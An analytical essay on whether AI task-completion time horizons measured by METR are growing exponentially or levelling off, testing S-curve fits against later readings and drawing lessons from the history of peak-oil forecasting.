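They also prove a theorem about a simpler case, the product of k S-curves whose inflections lie a fixed time α apart. Before the first inflection the product grows exponentially, like e^(kx), where x is time. Between the first and the last it behaves roughly like

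exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, which drops by one each time another component passes its inflection. Growth from a fixed set of staggered technologies should therefore slow step by step. METR's series instead sped up, with its doubling time shortening from about seven months to about four. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because reasoning starts from zero in it, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

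The paper's stated aim is to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible. It acknowledges that nobody has validated the assumption that the technologies multiply, and that two components may be too few. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, changed from a question to *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still claims that the inflection point has already passed, and also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

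### The ceiling and the readings that followed

The paper does not report the ceiling γ, but its other numbers nearly determine it. A logistic curve with its inflection on 6 June 2025 that passes through METR's readings for o1 (39 minutes) and GPT-5 (137 minutes) levels off at about 3.6 hours. The published error also limits the ceiling. With a mean squared error of 27.37 across fifteen models, the fitted curve can't have missed any one model by more than 20 minutes, so it was at most 157 minutes at GPT-5. GPT-5 came out after the inflection, when the curve was above half its ceiling, so the ceiling must be less than twice 157 minutes, or 5.2 hours.

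METR had already published a reading above 3.6 hours. On 19 December 2025 it put Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a very wide margin of error. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which it now puts at 11 hours 59 minutes. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week in November.

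The table compares these readings with the S-curve just described and with an exponential through the same two points, o1 and GPT-5:

| Model | Date | METR's reading | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes | 8 minutes | 14 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 39 minutes | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 2.9 hours | 4.0 hours |
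| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.2 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 3.6 hours | 17 hours |

The S-curve fitted the past so well because it matches GPT-4o better than the exponential does. It is too low for every later model, by a factor that grows to about eleven.

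Part of the gap arose because METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks with a larger one in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. Raising the S-curve's ceiling in the same proportion gives 5.6 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is still about twice that. The single S-curve's ceiling was therefore too low, as is usual when logistic curves are fitted to early data.

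The two-part model lasted longer. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when seven-month doublings from GPT-5 would have reached 6.7 hours. In the model, reasoning quality can at most double after its inflection point, so if base ability had nearly levelled off by then, the plateau would be no higher than about 13 hours, or 21 hours on the newer set of tasks. The November reading for GPT-6 Astra is well above both figures.

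### What the measurements can no longer show

An S-curve with a ceiling of a few hours is now ruled out. It is much harder to tell whether growth has stayed exponential, because the highest measurements are very uncertain. METR, which publishes the measurements on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned there since May 2026 that those above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use.

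METR's task set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer and none takes more than 30 hours. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so estimating it requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. For a model that succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimate has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. The human times are doubtful too. A statistician who works with METR has said that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks, and that the other times were estimates.

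In March 2026 METR tested how much its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 depends on such choices:

| Choice | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, with the correction for noise | 5 h 20 min |

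The second row is the strangest, because better performance gives a shorter horizon. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and these failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses at a shorter length. The fall in the fourth row comes almost entirely from five machine-learning tasks that METR had published, on which Claude Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

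Most of the changes that METR tried lowered the estimate, though nearly always within the margin of error, which is very wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The last row of the table is slightly below the rescaled ceiling of 5.6 hours, so a single S-curve could still have been defended in March, but only by taking the least favourable reading of each uncertain choice. That defence would then have had to account for Claude Mythos Preview.

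The same noise makes less extreme S-curves hard to rule out. If the ceiling were a working month, or 167 hours, a model at 12 hours would be only 7% below the early exponential and one at 40 hours would be 24% below, because the shortfall equals the share of the ceiling already reached, as on the oil curves. METR's margin of error is often a factor of two in each direction, which is larger than either gap. The data after February 2026 rule out an early, low ceiling, but they do not show that growth has stayed exponential.

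METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Faisal gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. This is the best evidence so far that growth did not slow during 2026. But longer tasks are harder to time, so the new measurements probably have some of the same problems as the old ones.

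### Four curves through the same points

METR had considered an S-curve before Ge and colleagues, who say that it put the inflection of a sigmoid far in the future and therefore ruled out an early plateau. The third version of METR's paper reports no such fit. It says that without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR's web page adds that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

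METR correctly describes this difficulty, which Hubbert's critics also found in oil data. But the web page's description of the logistic as "a poor fit" is too strong, because a logistic with a high enough ceiling fits the early data as well as the exponential does.

A statistical reanalysis from early 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, shows how widely the possible curves differ. It borrows a method from educational testing that gives each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ability behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon, and the reanalysis models it as following one of four paths over time. A straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, a quadratic or a power law can make it grow faster than that, and an S-curve means ability reaches a ceiling.

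All four fitted METR's data up to GPT-5.2 about equally well, even when the test was to predict results left out of the fit. Their forecasts were very different:

| Path of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

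The S-curve here differs from the one Ge and colleagues fitted because it bends the logarithm of the horizon instead of the horizon itself, so it can follow an exponential closely for years and still level off. A horizon of one working week in late 2026 is no evidence against a path that levels off below a month. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, and the later reading of 3.6 months is slightly below its 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. If that difference is real, it favours the accelerating curves.

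Researchers connected with METR replied in the comments. One pointed out that the reanalysis had used only recent models, and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best on the full record back to 2019. The reanalysis then added the older models, and the four paths still fitted about equally well, although none matched the change of pace around 2024 well. According to the reanalysis, METR also overstates horizons at 80% success about tenfold, but the critics had the better case on this point. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. He or she thought the two models differed because the reanalysis had treated rough estimates of human time as measurements.

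### Alexander and Lindy's law

If the data cannot determine which curve is right, a forecaster needs another starting point. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, proposes one. Alexander agrees that every exponential ends eventually, but he objects that people keep announcing the end at whatever moment they happen to be looking. The United Nations kept forecasting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and the World Energy Outlook made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. He puts the S-curve of Ge and colleagues first among these mistakes because the next major model clearly contradicted it.

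The best way to predict the end of a trend, he says, is to understand its cause. An engineer could have calculated that ramjets would stop setting speed records at about 3,500 km/h. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another s years is

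T / (T + s)

Alexander dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, so T is 7. The chance that it continues for at least two more years is 7/9, which leaves the 22% that he gives for an earlier end. The median is another seven years. (He also calls this the average, but the average of this distribution is infinite.)

The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's rule counts the time since the trend last changed, and METR's series changed in about 2024, when horizons began to double roughly every four months instead of every seven. Counting from then, T is 2 years, and the chance that the current pace ends within two years is 50%. The rule doesn't determine which starting date is right. It also doesn't predict whether the trend will slow down or speed up, and the reanalysis found that accelerating curves fit well.

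Oil is a fair test of Lindy's law because its output had grown, with interruptions, since about 1860. In 1956 the law would have given American output a 13% chance of peaking within fourteen years, and output did peak in that time. In 1998 it would have given world output a 5% chance of peaking by 2005, the date Campbell and Laherrère had forecast, but total world output kept growing. The law would therefore have been a poor guide in 1956, when Hubbert had a sensible estimate of total recoverable oil, and a good one in 1998, when the estimates were too low.

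Alexander also chose his examples because they were failed calls, so they cannot show how often such calls go wrong. But he reasonably asks anyone who says that AI will level off below some worrying point either to present a model of what will stop it or to explain why the trend should be expected, by default, to end sooner than Lindy's law suggests.

### Slowdowns with a stated cause

Some forecasts of a slowdown name a cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post about METR's revised series, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. While that share is small, a developer can multiply spending on reinforcement learning many times over without a much larger budget. Afterwards, that spending can grow only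 as fast as the budget. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not come by November 2026, though the predicted period runs to the end of 2027.

The use of AI in AI research can work against saturation. METR's study of Anthropic found that benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the reason and attributed most of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research. It also warned that the scores cover tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

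The strongest dissent now concerns work outside benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with figures OpenAI has published about its own staff's use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies.

Horizons were already known to be shorter on some kinds of work. METR (2026) itself found them 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. A shorter horizon changes the forecast little if the growth rate is the same. Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, and calculated that month-long tasks were 4.8 years away. Halving the horizon adds only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8. Naam's claim is about the growth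 rate, so it would matter a great deal if it held up. But the record covers only four months at one company, and American oil discoveries also seemed to be declining after a few poor years in the 1950s.

METR has some evidence on messy work, but it comes from fairly clean tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks from 0 to 16 for messiness, such as unclear goals or resources that can run out. Success fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness. But on tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both messy and clean tasks. The average messiness score was only 3.2 and no task scored above 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

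The November update went further in that direction. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. A computer cannot easily check the answers to either task, so reinforcement learning has less feedback to train on. These results fit the view that the successors to human text help mainly where answers are checkable. But each is the first measurement on a new kind of task, so neither can show whether a curve is still steepening.

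## Checking a claimed inflection point in an AI trend

People who claim that a trend is saturating usually show a curve that fits the past closely. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper on S-curves in forecasting, finds that such fits are often impressive in retrospect but tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. The method is therefore weakest when someone claims that a trend has just turned. Oil forecasters made most of their mistakes in the same situation, and a reader can check for many of those mistakes with published figures and a little arithmetic.

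### Name the quantity and the reason it must stop

Conventional crude seems to have levelled off from about 2005 while total oil output kept rising, so whether a forecast of the peak was right could depend on which of the two it counted. "AI progress" is even vaguer than "oil output". METR's time horizon has no built-in maximum, so anyone who fits an S-curve to it should explain why it would level off.

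The horizon also measures something narrower than its name suggests. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, much like recent hires, and the tasks are well specified. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average like this can keep rising while some kinds of task remain out of reach, so the horizon is weak evidence about any one kind of work.

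Whether an S-curve fits can depend on which quantity is measured. Theodore Modis, writing in the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, recalls that many people fitted S-curves to cumulative COVID-19 infections in 2020, which worked in some countries. In most of the United States, the logistic curve instead fitted daily infections, which rose in two S-shaped steps between March and July and levelled off after each. Modis thinks the plateaus show how many infections Americans were willing to tolerate, in which case the ceiling could move whenever that tolerance changed.

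### Find the ceiling outside the curve

The 2018 refit of the world oil curve implied that only 500 billion barrels were left to produce, while proved reserves were 1,707 billion. This gap alone cast doubt on the fit, even though the curve matched cumulative production well.

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data implies a time-horizon ceiling of about 3.6 hours, but they give no independent reason why AI systems should stop there. They suggest that progress slowed because enlarging models and training sets had become prohibitively expensive. To derive a ceiling from that, they would need to estimate how much developers can spend and how much each extra dollar lengthens the horizon. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, asks sceptics for calculations of this sort, beginning with the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress.

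Any such estimate will be rough, so it helps to know how much the date of the inflection depends on it. For two ceilings K₁ and K₂, the delay formula from the oil curves becomes

delay = doubling time × log₂(K₂/K₁)

With a four-month doubling time, each doubling of the ceiling delays the inflection by four months. Suppose one forecaster expects horizons to level off at 8 hours, a working day, and another at 167 hours, a working month. The second ceiling is 20.9 times the first, or 4.4 doublings, so the delay is about 17 months. Here is the same calculation for a working year, and for the slower pace that METR measured over 2019 to 2025:

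| Ceiling | Horizon at the inflection | Delay with 4-month doublings | Delay with 7-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4 hours | none | none |
| 167 hours | 84 hours | 17.5 months | 31 months |
| 2,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 32 months | 56 months |

At the faster pace, a 250-fold disagreement about the ceiling changes the date by less than three years. That helps anyone who only wants the date, but most people who ask whether AI is levelling off want to know what the systems will be able to do by then, and the estimates of that range from half a day's work to half a year's.

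### Report every ceiling that fits

Cleveland and Kaufmann found that American oil data up to 1988 fitted a URR of 160 Gb almost as well as one of 250 Gb. METR's data allow a much wider range. The table below uses the readings METR published in January 2026. Each curve passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, November 2025), so the columns for o3 and GPT-5 show how well it fits between those two points. The last column is a forecast.

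| Ceiling | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 91 minutes | 197 minutes | 7.7 hours |
| 167 hours | 82 minutes | 165 minutes | 27 hours |
| 2,000 hours | 82 minutes | 164 minutes | 30 hours |
| None (exponential) | 82 minutes | 164 minutes | 30 hours |
| Measured | 121 minutes | 214 minutes | about 40 hours |

METR's intervals run from 74 to 201 minutes for o3 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5, so all four curves are consistent with them. The 8-hour curve comes closest to both readings, so an analyst choosing by goodness of fit in November 2025 would have picked it. But three months later, METR's standard figure for the next Claude Opus model was 12 hours. The other three curves were nearly identical up to November 2025, and even the GPT-6 Astra reading is not enough to tell them apart.

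In November 2025, it would have been fair to say that any ceiling from about 8 hours upwards fitted the data. One warning sign in a published fit is an inflection placed at the latest data point, because the fitted ceiling is then automatically twice the latest reading, whatever the true ceiling is.

### Change the shape and the scale

Two flexible curves fitted the American oil data equally well but gave totals of 445 and 235 Gb. The four paths in the statistical reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* differ in the same way. The 95% interval for reaching a time horizon of 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight line and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic.

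The reanalysis also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. The range of likely dates after the fit was nearly the same as the range assumed beforehand, so the data had added almost no information about the date. Forecasters could check an estimated ceiling the same way, by publishing the ranges they considered likely before and after the fit.

An analyst should also fit the curve on both a raw and a logarithmic scale. The June 2025 inflection in METR's series came from a fit to raw minutes. An inflection that appears on only one scale depends on how the analyst chose to weight the errors.

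Each horizon estimate also depends on the shape of the curve METR fits to a model's success rate against task length. METR (2026) tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve. The reasonable ones lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and older models generally changed less. A version that gives every model the same slope best predicted results on held-out tasks. Adopting some of these alternatives would bend the top of the trend downward without any change in the AI systems. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which had a similar but smaller effect, lowering recent horizons by up to 20%.

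Combining estimates from different sets of tasks can also create a false bend in a trend or hide a real one. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The measured doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

### Backtest the method, and look for the next technique

Nehring backtested Hubbert's method in the Permian Basin and found that it failed even with data from eight years after the peak. Claims that an AI trend is saturating rarely come with such a test, partly because the data record is short.

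A crude backtest is still possible with METR's original tasks, on which GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023. A later version of GPT-4 reached 8.5 minutes that November, and GPT-4o reached 9.2 minutes in May 2024. The only logistic curve through all three readings has its inflection in February 2023 and a ceiling of 9.4 minutes. Fifteen months after GPT-4o, GPT-5 reached 137 minutes on the same tasks, almost fifteen times that ceiling. METR did not publish time horizons until 2025, so nobody made this forecast, but fitting a logistic curve to the readings would have produced it.

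Simulations suggest that more readings of the same kind would not have helped. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* describes fits to points generated from a known logistic. The fitting program failed to converge when the points stopped at the inflection, and adding more points in that range made no difference. With points up to two units past the inflection, estimates of the main parameter ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. Extending the points by one more unit narrowed the range to 0.90 to 1.18.

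The GPT-4 curve failed for much the same reason that a forecast for Illinois made in 1935, just before the seismograph arrived, would have failed. Four months after GPT-4o, reasoning training arrived with o1-preview. Users had been prompting models to write out their reasoning for some time, but training models to do it was new. A forecaster can therefore look for techniques that people already use on too small a scale to show in the record. For American oil in 2005, these would have included horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing.

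The trend also depends on whether anyone will pay for the next technique. Alexander describes the airspeed record as the product of three or four generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising with the ramjet because there was too little economic or regulatory will to build a successor.

### Say in advance what would refute the claim

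Kenneth Deffeyes moved his predicted date for peak oil several times without changing his method. A forecaster can avoid this by publishing, along with the curve, what data would show that the curve is wrong.

A check for an inflection point has to allow for measurement error. On a logistic curve, the value at the inflection is exactly half of what the early exponential would have given. In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. If the model sat exactly at an inflection point, uninterrupted exponential growth would have put it at 640 minutes, which is inside the interval. The estimate is therefore compatible with both an inflection and no slowdown at all.

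Claude Opus 4.5 looked like a slowdown. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, time horizons doubled every 89 days, and at that pace Claude Opus 4.5 should have reached about 500 minutes. It fell 36% short, which on a logistic curve implies a ceiling of about 15 hours. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, 18% below the expected 14.6, and the same calculation gave a ceiling of 66 hours. Even that is probably too low, because the 12-hour figure includes METR's March 2026 correction and the older readings do not.

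Errors in successive readings are partly correlated because neighbouring models attempt mostly the same tasks. METR's intervals describe what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, so comparisons between neighbouring models are probably somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest. But METR has also published a warning from a main contributor to its original paper that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

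Waiting helps more than arguing about one measurement. With four-month doublings, a logistic curve is at a third of the value extrapolated from its early exponential growth four months after the inflection, and at a fifth after eight months. The fivefold gap is much larger than METR's usual error. But the exponential is also uncertain. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and extrapolations from the two ends differ by a factor of 2.2 after a year.

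These figures allow a test. Taking the reading of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at face value, and assuming doublings every four months, an exponential gives 320 hours by September 2027, while a logistic with a ceiling of 167 hours gives about 120. If METR's error margins stay in proportion to those for Claude Opus 4.5, a reading of 120 hours would have an upper limit of about 270, which would count against the exponential. A reading of 320 hours would have a lower limit of about 170, just above the logistic's ceiling. A result in between would leave both curves possible.

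By this standard, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon did not refute a ceiling of 8 hours, because its interval began at 5 hours. The forecaster also needs to say whose measurements count. METR does not test every model, and its list of recent models without a horizon has included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A gap on its chart may reflect METR's workload.

### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

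Oil is finite, so total production has a ceiling, and Hubbert could be right about that even if he misjudged its level. The ceiling on an AI trend may have quite different causes.

An apparent inflection point may come from the test rather than the models. METR (2026) reported in February that even its enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated. Once models solve almost all the tasks, the chart will stop being informative and may flatten even if the models are still improving. The remedy is a harder test. Oil production data don't really have this problem, because meters can keep measuring higher output.

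The limit on an AI trend may come from its inputs, such as money, chips, electricity or text. This case is closer to oil, but most of these inputs limit the rate of progress more than its total. A company that can't increase its spending next year can still spend as much as it did this year, and its researchers can find ways to use the money better. Even text, which is the closest of these to a fixed stock, can be reused.

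No known fact about software engineering or computers limits how long a task an AI system could complete. Growth in task length could still stop, but a ceiling fitted to that trend doesn't correspond to any known limit, whereas Hubbert's corresponded to the oil in the ground.

"Peak AI" would be a poor name for the inflection, because a time horizon corresponds to cumulative oil production, not to output. Oil output falls after its peak, but a time horizon would keep rising after its inflection and double once more before levelling off.

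The oil record is far better than the AI record in one respect, because operators metered their output for a century and METR's series covers only a few years of noisy estimates. AI forecasts can be checked sooner, though. Hubbert waited fourteen years to learn whether his American forecast was right, but the S-curve of February 2026 looked doubtful within two weeks.

### Exponential forecasts need the same checks

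Failed saturation calls don't show that exponential forecasts are safe. By 1930 American oil output had been doubling about every 8.7 years for half a century, much longer than any AI trend has lasted. Suppose that someone had extended that growth, starting from Hubbert's figure of 100 million barrels for 1903:

| Year | Exponential forecast (Gb) | Actual output (Gb) |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
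| 1970 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | about 1,700 | 5.0 |

The forecast is 2.6 times too high after 25 years and six times too high after 40. By 1970 it implies cumulative production of about 260 Gb, more than the country had produced by the end of 2021. For 2025 alone, it implies production about equal to the world's proved reserves in 2016. David White's 1919 estimate of an 11.3 Gb total, by contrast, was far too low. Neither the trend nor the best available estimate of the ceiling would have given a good long-range forecast in 1930.

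Exponential forecasts about AI have also missed, so far by being too low. Applying the 207-day doubling time in METR's original paper to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute time horizon gives 6.4 hours for September 2026. METR measured GPT-6 Astra at about six times that, though it had changed its tasks in the meantime. A forecaster who uses the newer pace should therefore give a range of doubling times, try curves that bend in either direction, and explain why the pace of the last two years is a better guide than the pace of the five before.

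The forecaster should also say where the money, chips and tasks will come from. A time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 that doubles every four months would reach about 164,000 hours by September 2030. That is 82 years of full-time work for one person, and METR could not time anyone on such a task.
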